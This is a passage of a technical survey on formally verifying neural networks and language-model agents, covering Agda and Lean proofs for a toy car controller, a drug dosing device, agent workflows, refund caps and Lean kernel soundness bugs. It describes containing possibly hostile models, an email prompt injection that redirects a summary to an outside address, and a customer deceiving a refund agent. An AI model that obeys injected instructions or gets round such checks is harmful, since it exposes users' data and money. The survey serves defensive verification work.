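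Ranges are much faster to compute. Since a and b are each at most 1, y is at most 2, but this bound is too weak. Bounding a and b with straight lines gives a better one. For every x in the range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. The x cancels in the sum, so y is at most 1.

If the lines are still too loose, the solver picks a unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes tighter lines for each. α,β-CROWN combines the two methods on graphics processors (GPUs). It won the latest annual competition for such tools, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026).

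### Splitting the proof

A bound on a network's output doesn't show that a car stays on the road. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the world model and Φ the safety property of the whole system. The goal is to prove Φ(W(S(N))). Daggitt and colleagues do this with a condition ψ on the network alone:

ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. (ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))))

The solver proves the left half, that the network meets ψ. The proof assistant proves the right half, that any function f that meets ψ keeps the system safe. The right half doesn't depend on the weights, so it remains valid when someone retrains the network, and only the solver has to run again. The difficult part is finding a ψ strong enough to imply safety but simple enough for a solver to check. An earlier project by Samuel Teuber and others used the same split, but joined the halves with a pen-and-paper proof.

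### Why the car stays on the road

In the Agda model, the car's state consists of the wind speed, its position across the road, its velocity in that direction and the latest sensor reading. Given a wind shift and a sensor error, the next state is, in simplified notation:

```
wind′     = wind + shift
position′ = position + velocity + wind′
sensor′   = position′ + error′
velocity′ = velocity + controller(sensor′, sensor)
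```

The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it while its position is between −3 and 3. With the same limits as before, 1 for each wind shift and 0.25 for the sensor error, the safety theorem has this type:

```agda
finalState-onRoad : ∀ xs → All ValidObservation xs → OnRoad (finalState xs)
```

Here `xs` is a list of shifts and errors of any length. The condition ψ is that whenever both sensor readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

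|controller(sensor′, sensor) + 2 · sensor′ − sensor| < 1.25

Safety follows from an invariant with three parts:

- The car is on the road.
- The last sensor reading was off by at most 0.25.
- The sum position + velocity + wind is strictly between −2 and 2.

A car at rest in the middle of the road, with no wind and an exact reading, meets all three. Suppose they hold before a step. The new position is the old sum plus the shift, so it is strictly between −3 and 3, and the car is still on the road. Both readings are then within the range ψ covers.

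It remains to bound the new sum. During the step the car moved by velocity + wind′, which is therefore equal to position′ − position. This gives

position′ + velocity′ + wind′ = 2 · position′ − position + controller(sensor′, sensor)

Replacing the positions on the right with sensor readings changes the result by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. By ψ, the new sum is then strictly within 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 of zero, so the invariant holds again. Induction extends this to a list of any length, so the guarantee has no time limit.

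One line of ordinary code, `sensor − 2 * sensor′`, makes the left side of ψ exactly 0, so this car doesn't need a network. The margin of 1.25 leaves room to optimise a network for other aims, such as a smoother ride. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the car a toy example and see the wider challenge as designing systems whose safety-critical properties are provable while the network optimises everything else.

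The theorem limits how fast the wind changes but not how strong it gets. If the wind shifts by 1 in the same direction 100 times, it pushes the car 100 units sideways per step. The theorem still holds, because the model lets the car steer against the wind at any speed.

### Writing the condition once

The solver, the proof assistant and the software that trains the network all need ψ. Each has its own input language, and if someone writes ψ separately for each, the versions may not agree. The units can differ too. In the 2024 version of the car, the program rescales each reading from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1 before the network receives it, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. A solver's query about the network contains 0.90625, which an engineer has to convert back to metres to relate it to the road.

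Vehicle is a small typed language in which the engineer writes ψ once, in metres. Its compiler then produces three translations:

- For training, it produces a loss function, a number that measures how badly the network violates ψ and that training tries to reduce. Networks often don't learn such a property from data alone. Even a low loss doesn't guarantee ψ, so a solver has to check the trained network.
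- For the solver Marabou, it produces two searches, one for readings that push the quantity in ψ to 1.25 or above and one for readings that push it to −1.25 or below. If neither search has a solution, ψ holds. If one does, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into metres.
- For the proof assistant, it produces a file that declares the network as a function without a definition and states ψ as a fact about it.

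The proof assistant does not check the solver's answer. In the file shown in Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, the controller is a `postulate`, and a macro looks up the stored result of the Marabou run. Vehicle also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if anyone changes the network afterwards. In Rocq, ψ is an axiom. A bug in Marabou could therefore cause the proof assistant to accept a false ψ, on which the car theorem depends.

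Daggitt and colleagues proved the car theorem in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, and all four proofs rely on the solver in this way. This is easiest to see in the Isabelle version, where ψ is an explicit assumption of the theorem instead of a global axiom. Imandra already has a verified checker for proofs that Marabou can produce, but Vehicle doesn't use it yet.

### A drug dose in continuous time

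The main case study in the 2026 paper is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Unlike the car, which moves in steps, the concentration of the drug in a patient's blood changes continuously. A network with about 9,000 weights takes the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose.

The world model is a standard equation for the concentration that a single dose D causes after time t:

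C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

V is the blood volume, and kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The condition on the network is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds the safe limit:

c + C(N(x), t*) ≤ C_safe

The system leaves enough time between doses for each one to pass its peak before the next. Safety then follows by induction on the number of doses. After a new dose, the concentration from earlier doses can only fall, and the new dose adds at most its peak. The total therefore stays within the limit at every moment, not just when the device gives a dose.

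In the published example, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5, V is 10 and the limit is 30. A dose of one unit adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration, so at a concentration of 20 the network may give up to about 240 units. Marabou can't calculate with exponentials, so the specification uses decimal bounds, such as 0.4149 and 0.415 for e^(−kₑt*), and Rocq proves that the exact value lies between them. The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

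The condition Marabou checked is slightly different, because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities. In the exported file, the network may give any dose below 0.001 once the concentration is within 1% of the limit. At the limit, such a dose would raise the concentration to about 30.00004. This is harmless to a patient, but the formula above doesn't allow it.

The case study used simulated data, and the theorem's guarantee for an actual patient depends on how accurate the values of kₐ, kₑ and V are for that patient. The theorem also sets no lower limit on treatment, so a network that always gives a tiny dose meets the condition, although the infection would go untreated.

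### Networks as Lean programs

Vehicle keeps the network outside the proof assistant. With TorchLean (George, Cruden and colleagues, *TORCHLEAN*, 2026), developers can write networks in Lean in the style of PyTorch, and train, run and verify them there.

In a dependently typed language, the type of a tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions) can include its shape, as `Mat n m` does in Agda. A network with mismatched layers then doesn't compile. In PyTorch, such a mistake appears only when the program runs, and sometimes it produces wrong numbers without an error. For example, PyTorch can automatically stretch a small tensor to match a larger one, while TorchLean requires the program to state this step.

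TorchLean also gives each network one definition for all purposes. Usually a developer exports the trained network to another format for the verifier, and the exported copy may treat the edges of an image differently from the running one. A proof about the copy is then a proof about a different function. TorchLean translates the program into a graph of operations, and a single Lean definition determines what the graph computes. The kind of number is a parameter of this definition:

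| Numbers | Use |
|---|---|
| real numbers | theorems |
| 32-bit floating-point numbers | running the network |
| intervals or straight-line bounds | verification |

Training uses the same graph. George and colleagues proved that, for the supported operations, backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how to adjust the weights, computes the correct derivative if each operation's derivative rule is correct.

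An outside solver can still search for bounds, but Lean checks what it finds. For the network with two units, the check amounts to this:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h1 : -1 ≤ x) (h2 : x ≤ 1) :
    max x 0 + max (-x) 0 ≤ 1 := by
  have a : max x 0 ≤ (x + 1) / 2 :=
    max_le (by linarith) (by linarith)
  have b : max (-x) 0 ≤ (1 - x) / 2 :=
    max_le (by linarith) (by linarith)
  linarith
```

The two lines are the certificate. As with Lyapunov functions, they are much harder to find than to check. The solver finds them and Lean checks them, so a bug in the solver can't make Lean accept a false bound.

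The guarantee doesn't extend to GPUs. Fast training and execution use GPU programs that Lean calls but can't inspect, and George and colleagues describe these programs as interfaces, not as verified code. They also specify faster versions of attention, the central operation in language models, and relate them to the standard definition with equality theorems. These theorems concern the mathematical definitions, so someone who runs the network on a GPU still has to assume that the GPU program computes the same function.

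### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the running network rounds every result to a format that may have 32 bits or, after compression, as few as 4. A property can hold for the real-number function and fail for the rounded one. George and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to refute verified claims about networks.

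The query language VNN-LIB, which most solvers in the competition read, used to make no distinction between real and floating-point numbers. Its first version had no formal syntax, types or semantics, so solvers accepted incompatible dialects. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines all three and formalises the new version in Agda. A query now declares the type of its numbers. With `float32`, it is about the network as it runs. If the query's author chooses `real`, they explicitly permit the solver to reason about real numbers and accept that the answer may be wrong for the running network.

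ONNX, the standard file format for networks, has no formal semantics, so Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to any "network theory", a list of what a file format must supply, including the function that each network computes. The Agda code shows that the definitions fit together, and others can use it to prove solvers or translators correct. It doesn't verify any existing solver, and nobody has yet supplied the network theory for ONNX.

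The rules of the 2026 competition show how awkward rounding is in practice. The organisers ran each proposed counterexample through a fixed version of the standard ONNX software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample received full points. But it didn't count against a tool that had proved the opposite, so two contradictory answers could both score.

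As with the tank, a developer can treat rounding in the car's controller as a disturbance. If Marabou proves ψ with 1.24 in place of 1.25, the car theorem still holds as long as rounding changes the controller's output by no more than 0.01. Someone then has to prove that bound, which is plausible for a small network with 32-bit numbers but much harder for one with 4-bit weights.

### How large the networks are

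The 2026 competition ran from tiny synthetic networks to an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and other trained constants):

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | changing some or all pixels slightly doesn't change the class |
| image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | the same, for any pixels |
| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the same, for changes of at most 1/255 per pixel |
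| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | limits on the advice in given ranges of flight states |
| safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | the certificate is valid in the whole state space |

The table lists the network sizes that teams entered, which doesn't mean that any tool solved every problem for the largest networks. The properties are also more demanding for the smaller networks. Each image classifier problem covers slightly altered versions of one picture, whereas the certificates, which serve as barrier functions, have to hold in every state. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times the size of the largest entry and 90,000 times the size of the largest vision transformer, which uses attention as language models do.

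One benchmark came with results from the solver α,β-CROWN, which ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image on classifiers that the benchmark's designer had trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the network with the most proofs classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of all test images, the solver proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel could make the answer wrong. When the changes could be four times as large, the best network classified 57.2% correctly, with a proof for 35.5%.

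The competition also gives a reason to want certificates. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one. But outside a few synthetic benchmarks with known answers, a false "proved" is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. The runner-up, vibecheck, is a verifier built with Claude Code in two months. If a small checker confirmed every answer, it wouldn't matter whether a person or an AI model had written the solver.

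### Why "does not deceive" has no such condition yet

The car's physics can be modelled in a few lines, and ψ is an inequality between two inputs and one output. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to natural language, which has no comparably clear standard of correctness.

EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and one problem in the competition is about recognising when a user is asking about this. The benchmark uses a language model to turn each such question, and reworded versions of it, into lists of 30 numbers, then takes the smallest box that contains them all. The solver has to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right label to every point in the box.

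This ψ is precise, but it covers little of what people mean by honesty. A new wording of the question may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. The classifier also only detects the question, so the chatbot could still answer it with a lie.

A condition for "does not deceive" would have to connect what a reply asserts, what the system represents as true, and what the user comes to believe. Engineers have no world model for the user's beliefs. A narrower condition leaves out the user and requires only that the system never assert something it represents as false.

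Part of this could be written as a query, since Roy and colleagues allow queries in VNN-LIB 2.0 to constrain a network's internal values as well as its outputs. But someone would first have to find a formula on those values that holds exactly when the system represents a given statement as true. Researchers can train a classifier to guess this from internal values, but they can test it only on examples where they already know the answer. A proof that relied on the classifier would show only that the replies agree with it, so the system could still deceive wherever the classifier is wrong. The narrower condition would also allow a reply that misleads the user with carefully chosen true statements.

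## Language-model agents and their workflows

Researchers who work on language-model agents in proof languages apply types to the software around the model, because nobody can yet state "does not deceive" as a condition on the model itself. The function `runAgent` used types this way for one property, a limit on the number of steps. Later work applies the same idea to the workflow that sets the model's next task, the tool calls the model makes, the permissions for those calls and the records of what happened.

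### A model that may return anything

An agent framework is the ordinary software that passes a model's requests on to files, networks and payment systems. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used Dafny to prove that every action carried out by PocketFlow, a small framework, obeys a stated policy. Their code represents the model as a method without a body. The proof can rely only on the type of the method's result, so it has to cover every action of that type, including those that a hostile model would choose.

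The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other route to the outside world. Moon and Varshney also exclude truthfulness and deception, because their policies can cover only actions, events and the state of the system.

Other researchers check whether the framework's parts fit together. *$\lambda_A$* (Liu, 2026) defines a small typed language for composing agents and proves in Rocq that agent loops with a step limit terminate. A checker based on this language found 94.1% of 835 agent configurations from GitHub structurally incomplete. This overstates how many agents are broken, because many configurations leave the missing parts to Python code. When the checker read only the configuration files, 54% of its warnings were correct, compared with 96% to 100% on a sample of 175 for which it also read the Python code.

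### The three layers of Lean4Agent

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, represent a workflow as a graph in Lean. Each node is a step with an English instruction, the variables it reads and writes, and a kind. For example, a node of kind `step` sees the conversation so far, and a node of kind `task` starts without it. Verification has three layers:

| Layer | When | What it checks | What decides |
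|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure | before the run | the workflow can reach every step, and some earlier step or input supplies each variable | Lean |
| 2. Meaning | before the run | the conditions that each step needs follow from what earlier steps establish | Lean, under an assumption about the model |
| 3. Record of a run | after the run | each step did establish its conditions | Lean, Python or another language model |

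For layer 2, a language model reads each instruction and writes a precondition and a postcondition for the step. Some conditions are exact, such as "this variable is valid JSON with these fields". Others are only English descriptions, which layer 3 gives to a language model to judge.

Layer 2 rests on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call *LLMExec*: if a step's precondition holds, the model can carry out the step so that its postcondition holds. For a workflow of two steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

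```lean
theorem chain {S : Type} (P Q R : S → Prop) (step1 step2 : S → S)
    (h1 : ∀ s, P s → Q (step1 s)) (h2 : ∀ s, Q s → R (step2 s)) :
    ∀ s, P s → R (step2 (step1 s)) :=
  fun s p => h2 _ (h1 s p)
```

The hypotheses `h1` and `h2` state the assumption about the model for each step. Lean checks only that the steps connect. If the second step needs a test report and the first establishes only that someone edited the code, the proof fails.

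The real assumption is weaker than `h1` and `h2`. It states that the model *can* meet the postcondition, not that it will, so the conclusion is only that the workflow can succeed. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that models usually do short tasks well, but small failure rates add up over many steps. A model that completes each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes a ten-step workflow about 60% of the time.

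People can easily overlook the errors that layer 2 finds. In one software-repair workflow made entirely of `task` steps, the checking step needed evidence from the repair step but couldn't see the conversation that contained the details. Another workflow judged the options of a multiple-choice question one after another in the same conversation, so its judgment of option A could influence its judgment of option B. Conditions on the flow of information catch such errors. Of 40 workflows for answering questions about papers, 21 failed layer 2, and only 8 still failed without these conditions.

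### What the gains measure

Wang and colleagues tested whether workflows that pass layer 2 also work better. They randomly chose 50 hard tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the workflows. For each benchmark, the researchers picked three that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five models: GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B.

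| Test | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 software tasks | 58.27% solved | 43.47% solved | 14.80 points |
| 100 paper questions | 36.60% correct | 27.53% correct | 9.07 points |

All five models did better with the passing workflows on both tests, with an average difference of 11.94 percentage points. But the comparison involves only twelve workflows, and a single workflow that scores 15 points below the others in its group lowers the group's average by 5 points. Wang and colleagues also report that smaller models generally gained more. That is true of the software tasks, where Gemma gained 27 points, but on the paper questions the two smaller models gained less on average than the three larger ones.

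In a second experiment, a language model revised a passing workflow after a failed run and tried the same problem again. This solved a further 7.47% of the software tasks on average. Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt and seeing the results of the software's tests. A comparison on 20 paper questions that the agents had first answered wrongly is more informative, because both methods had a second attempt and neither had test results. Revisions guided by layer 3 solved about 22% of these questions, and revisions without it solved about 15%.

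The conditions were fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 of them by hand and found mistakes in 36 (2.47%). Nearly all of the faulty conditions were too permissive, and correcting them didn't change which workflows passed.

These gains are evidence that a workflow solves more tasks when each step receives the information it needs, but not that the workflow is safe, because the benchmarks count only solved tasks. An agent that repaired the software and also sent the source code to a stranger would get the same score. Passing layer 2 doesn't restrict the model during the run, so the model can still ignore its instructions. Even with passing workflows, the agents failed 42% of the software tasks. In those runs, either some step didn't meet its postcondition or the conditions didn't correctly describe the task.

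Lean4AgenticRL rewards models in training for meeting such conditions at each stage of a task. The model first writes a plan, which defines the stages. Wang and colleagues give the final result the most weight. A step in a successful run earns 1.5 if its stage met its conditions and 0.5 if it didn't, while in a failed run the rewards are −0.8 and −1.2. These stage rewards apply only to tasks that the model solves in none of its attempts or in at least three quarters of them. The larger of the two trained models scored 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line work. Lean helps produce the training signal here, but it doesn't prove anything about what the trained model will do.

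### A refund agent with a spending cap

Tool calls are easier to constrain than workflow steps, because ordinary software carries them out. Suppose that a shop lets a language model answer complaints and pay refunds, up to a total of $500 a day. The model only requests refunds, and this Lean function decides which ones to pay:

```lean
structure Refund where
  order  : Nat
  amount : Nat

def total : List Refund → Nat
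  | []      => 0
  | r :: rs => r.amount + total rs

def approve (budget : Nat) : List Refund → List Refund
  | []      => []
  | r :: rs =>
    if r.amount ≤ budget then r :: approve (budget - r.amount) rs
    else approve budget rs
```

With a budget of 500 and requests for 120, 450 and 300, the function pays the first, which leaves 380. It refuses the second and pays the third. The total is 420. The cap holds for every list of requests:

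```lean
theorem cap_holds (rs : List Refund) :
    ∀ budget, total (approve budget rs) ≤ budget := by
  induction rs with
  | nil => intro budget; simp [approve, total]
  | cons r rs ih =>
    intro budget
    by_cases h : r.amount ≤ budget
    · have := ih (budget - r.amount)
      simp [approve, h, total]
      omega
    · simpa [approve, h] using ih budget
```

The proof is by induction on the list. If the function pays the first refund r, the induction hypothesis bounds the remaining payments by the budget minus r's amount, so the total stays within the budget. If it rejects r, the hypothesis applies directly. The theorem doesn't mention the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs, even if an attacker controls it.

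Suppose a customer who paid $40 for a lamp, order 17, falsely writes that the manager has approved a $400 refund. The model treats the message as true and requests a refund of 400 for order 17. Since 400 is less than 500, `approve` pays it. The theorem still holds, but the shop has refunded $360 more than the customer paid. Twelve refunds of $40 for the same lamp would also pass. Either way, the budget is nearly gone, and the function will refuse most customers with a valid claim that day.

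The shop can add rules that a refund must not exceed the price paid and that each order gets at most one refund. The price then has to come from the shop's database, because the model could repeat a false one. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the agent sends an ordinary tool call and writes no Lean, and the surrounding software looks up the facts the policy needs. The software also records each call before making it, so the agent can't repeat a one-time payment while the result of the first attempt is unknown.

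An agent that issues refunds might need a manager's approval for large ones, and each approval should be valid only once. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proves in Lean that an approval can't be used twice, for a model in which every use is added to a growing record. The proof doesn't show that a real approval service keeps this record correctly. Similar theorems cover other parts of an agent's surroundings, including its file access in *L3M* (2026) and its stored memories in *PerMIT* (2026). The *L3M* theorems assume that the file system behaves as expected, and the *PerMIT* theorems apply to a model of the software, not the deployed version.

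Even with all these rules in place, a customer can claim that an intact lamp arrived broken. The refund is $40, it is the first for that order, and a manager may even have approved it. It is wrong because the lamp is intact, a fact the database doesn't contain.

### Two agents and one budget

If the shop runs two copies of the agent, each with a $500 budget, both can obey the cap and together pay out $1,000. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives a similar example in which a system has $100,000, one agent may spend $45,000, and another may spend $60,000. The balance covers either payment alone, but if both agents check it at the same moment and then pay, they overspend by $5,000.

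In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, agents see only their own part of the system's state and can only propose changes. One central program, the meta-agent, takes the proposals one at a time, computes the state each would produce, and commits the change only if that state meets every invariant. Sterling developed the design for a medical billing problem in Arizona, where the number of drug tests the state's health programme covers depends on the patient's latest result. A billing agent with an outdated record would approve a test the programme won't pay for.

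Sterling describes the design in a typed lambda calculus, a small formal programming language, and proves these results:

- **Invariants:** if the first state meets every invariant, so does every later state, whatever the agents propose and in whatever order.
- **Confinement:** an agent's proposal depends only on its own part of the state and on outside responses, such as a language model's answer. Asking an agent for a proposal changes nothing in the state.
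- **Shared limits:** agents can't jointly break a limit that each respects alone. This follows from the first result.
- **Audit log:** every decision adds exactly one entry to the log, refusals include the reason, and entries never change.
- **Type safety:** a well-typed program can always take its next step, unless a part that it calls, such as an agent, never returns.

The first result has a short proof, because the meta-agent tests the invariants on the new state before committing it, just as `fill` tests the water level. It needs no assumption about the agents, but it does need several about everything else:

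- The invariants express what people want. Each can examine only the current state, so a ban on double refunds works only if the state includes a list of past refunds.
- Every change goes through the meta-agent, and the function that computes the new state always returns a result.
- The surrounding software records outside events correctly.
- If a human may override the meta-agent, every override also preserves the invariants, and the other agents wait for the human's decision.
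- The running code matches the calculus. Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate monitor for the behaviour that the types should prevent.

The proofs are written in prose, not in a proof assistant. Sterling notes that a language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing them and that earlier versions had errors. The main argument is simple enough for a reader to check by hand, but a formal version would be better evidence that the details are correct.

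### Plans that come with a proof

Agentic Redux checks one action at a time. Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), proposes that an agent submit its whole plan, with evidence that the plan is safe, before the first action. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their emails, and one email contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the email and may obey it. In Meijer's design, before anyone opens the emails, the model writes a plan to fetch them, summarise them and return the summary. Text in an email can't add a step to a finished plan. A dishonest tool description could still influence the plan as the model writes it, so a checker also looks for any path by which fetched emails could reach an outside address.

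Lean can't inspect a program of type `IO`. In a later talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, Meijer (2026) therefore has the model return the plan as data, much like the type `Program` for commands and responses, together with a Lean proof about the plan. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that the recipient's computer can check. Meijer considers it impossible to specify formally what a "safe answer" is, so the proofs concern only tool calls.

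Those specifications can also be incomplete. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires that both files are gone at the end. A plan that deletes every text file meets this requirement. The specification also has to state that all other files stay unchanged, which is called a frame condition.

*Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024) proposes Bastion, a similar system in F*. The agent receives a type `Cmd` and a few commands, for example to read or write a file. Because the implementation of `Cmd` is hidden, the type checker rejects any program that isn't built from these commands. People prove separately that the commands touch only the permitted folders. A second AI system can list permissions that a task doesn't need. The policy subtracts this list from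 the agent's normal permissions, so even a faulty list can't add any. Bastion could also require the agent to prove, for example, that an environmental intervention will probably have its intended effect. Omar and colleagues note that this would need a robust world model.

The designs differ in how far their developers have taken them:

| Design | What the agent submits | What exists |
|---|---|---|
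| Meijer's plans | a plan as data, with a proof | an implementation in a slightly different language, by Nada Amin of Harvard and others |
| Bastion | a program built from permitted commands, sometimes with a proof | the 2024 proposal for a prototype |
| Lean-Agent Protocol | an ordinary tool call, which other software turns into a Lean statement | code and an online demonstration |
| Scala harness | a program in Scala 3 | a system that its developers have tested on agent tasks |

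In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) describes the Lean-Agent Protocol for financial firms. An AI system translates rules such as "no trade above 10% of available capital" into Lean, which must then prove that each trade complies. Rashie promises mathematical proof that no forbidden trade can reach the market, but also identifies the translation as the main weakness, since a mistranslated rule would approve the wrong trades. The paper's claim that checks take microseconds relies on Amazon's measurements of a different system, which evaluated access rules and didn't check proofs.

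*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and Xu, 2026) describes a Scala harness whose types record which resources a piece of code can reach, though it doesn't use full dependent types. The compiler can then require code that handles secret data to have no side effects. In the paper's experiments, agents wrote such programs with no significant loss in task performance.

A plan fixed in advance suits the email summary better than the refunds. The refund agent must read a complaint before deciding on an amount, so its plan can only contain a step such as "pay the amount that the model chooses after reading". A proof about the plan can show that this amount will pass through `approve`, but the customer's message can still influence the amount.

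## What the type checker leaves to be trusted

Lean accepts `cap_holds`, the theorem that the shop's refunds never exceed the day's budget. Before the shop can rely on it, several things that nobody has proved must also be right. Together they form the trusted base:

| What must be right | What a fault there could do to the refund cap |
|---|---|
| the logic is consistent | Lean could prove both the cap and its opposite |
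| the kernel implements the logic correctly | Lean could accept a faulty proof |
| added axioms are true, and no step is missing or unchecked | the proof could rest on a false claim |
| the compiler preserves the program's meaning | the program that runs could differ from the one in the proof |
| outside code does what the program assumes | the payment service could pay twice |
| the hardware computes correctly | a memory error could change an amount |

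### The logic

If `cap_holds` were false, some budget and list of refunds would break the cap, and Lean could compute the total for that case and prove the theorem false. Since Lean has already proved the theorem true, its logic would be inconsistent. So if the logic is consistent, the cap holds. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes this argument for every statement that a single finite run could refute.

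Trusting a proof that a program eventually answers requires more than a consistent logic. A consistent logic can prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever, because no finite run can contradict the proof.

By Gödel's theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency, but its consistency is probably the item in the table least likely to fail. Two recent Lean checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem if set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

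### The kernel and its bugs

Every proof, whether a person or a program found it, must be written out in full in Lean's core language. The kernel, a comparatively small program, then checks every step. A bug in the kernel can let through a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows. Such bugs are usually called soundness bugs, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes them as rare.

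F* has a larger trusted base because it relies on the answers of an SMT solver. SMT solvers have soundness bugs too. The company TBTL found one in the solver cvc5 while testing its own verifier, and TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* traces it to a misplaced overflow check.

In 2026 soundness bugs in Lean became less rare. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few in many years, until strong AI models became good at finding them. A short spike of reports followed, for Lean's kernel, for other Lean checkers and for other proof assistants. On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only with code running in the same process as the kernel, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such code already had blunter ways to cheat. Four later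 bugs were more serious. The table shows how they fared with nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust:

| Fixed in 2026 | Fault in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | the kernel skipped some arguments of nested data types | only an old version, which had a bug of its own |
| 14 September | whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | no |
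| 14 September | the kernel could fail to recognise a proof as a proof | yes |
| 14 September | a 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted memory | no |

The July bug became public after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July that contained no placeholder. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A data type can have a parameter that none of its values use. When the kernel processed certain nested types, it dropped such parameters and so never checked the arguments supplied for them. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report and released a patched version the same day.

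Kumar's proof also got past a week-old copy of nanoda. That copy had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had just fixed, and it wrongly accepted the expression that the proof put in the unchecked place. Fooling two independent checkers took two bugs, as intended, but anyone who relies on this protection has to keep both programs up to date.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three September bugs, which the company's internal models had found. The bug in the third row shows how one skipped check can break the logic. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If a program could extract a number from a proof, it could get 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same statement, which would make 0 equal 1. Lean therefore forbids such extraction, but the kernel skipped the check when it failed to identify the value as a proof.

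The September bugs posed little risk to proofs written in good faith. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), triggering each one takes a deliberately constructed input. The Collatz bug requires code that sends a malformed data type straight to the kernel, because Lean's front end would reject it.

More checkers help only if they fail in different ways. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean, with proofs that parts of it are correct, and this work also exposed a soundness bug. But the checker derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. It did share the Collatz bug. The arena runs Lean checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept. It included 36 checkers by December.

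### Axioms and placeholders

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one:

```lean
axiom honest : ∀ r : Refund, r.amount ≤ 40

theorem oops : 400 ≤ 40 := honest (Refund.mk 17 400)
```

This compiles, because the axiom covers every possible refund, including one of 400. The command `#print axioms oops` reveals the problem by listing `honest`. For most theorems the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, or some of them:

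- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick a member of any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound`: related items become equal when a definition groups them together.

The placeholder `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`, even if it sits in some distant lemma. The other languages have similar escapes:

| Language | Ways to skip a proof | How to find them |
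|---|---|---|
| Rocq | `Admitted`, `Axiom` | `Print Assumptions` |
| Agda | `postulate` | the `--safe` mode rejects them |
| Idris | `believe_me` | search the source code |
| F* | `admit`, `assume` | the `--report_assumes` option |

The Agda proof that the car stays on the road can't compile in `--safe` mode, because it postulates the neural controller.

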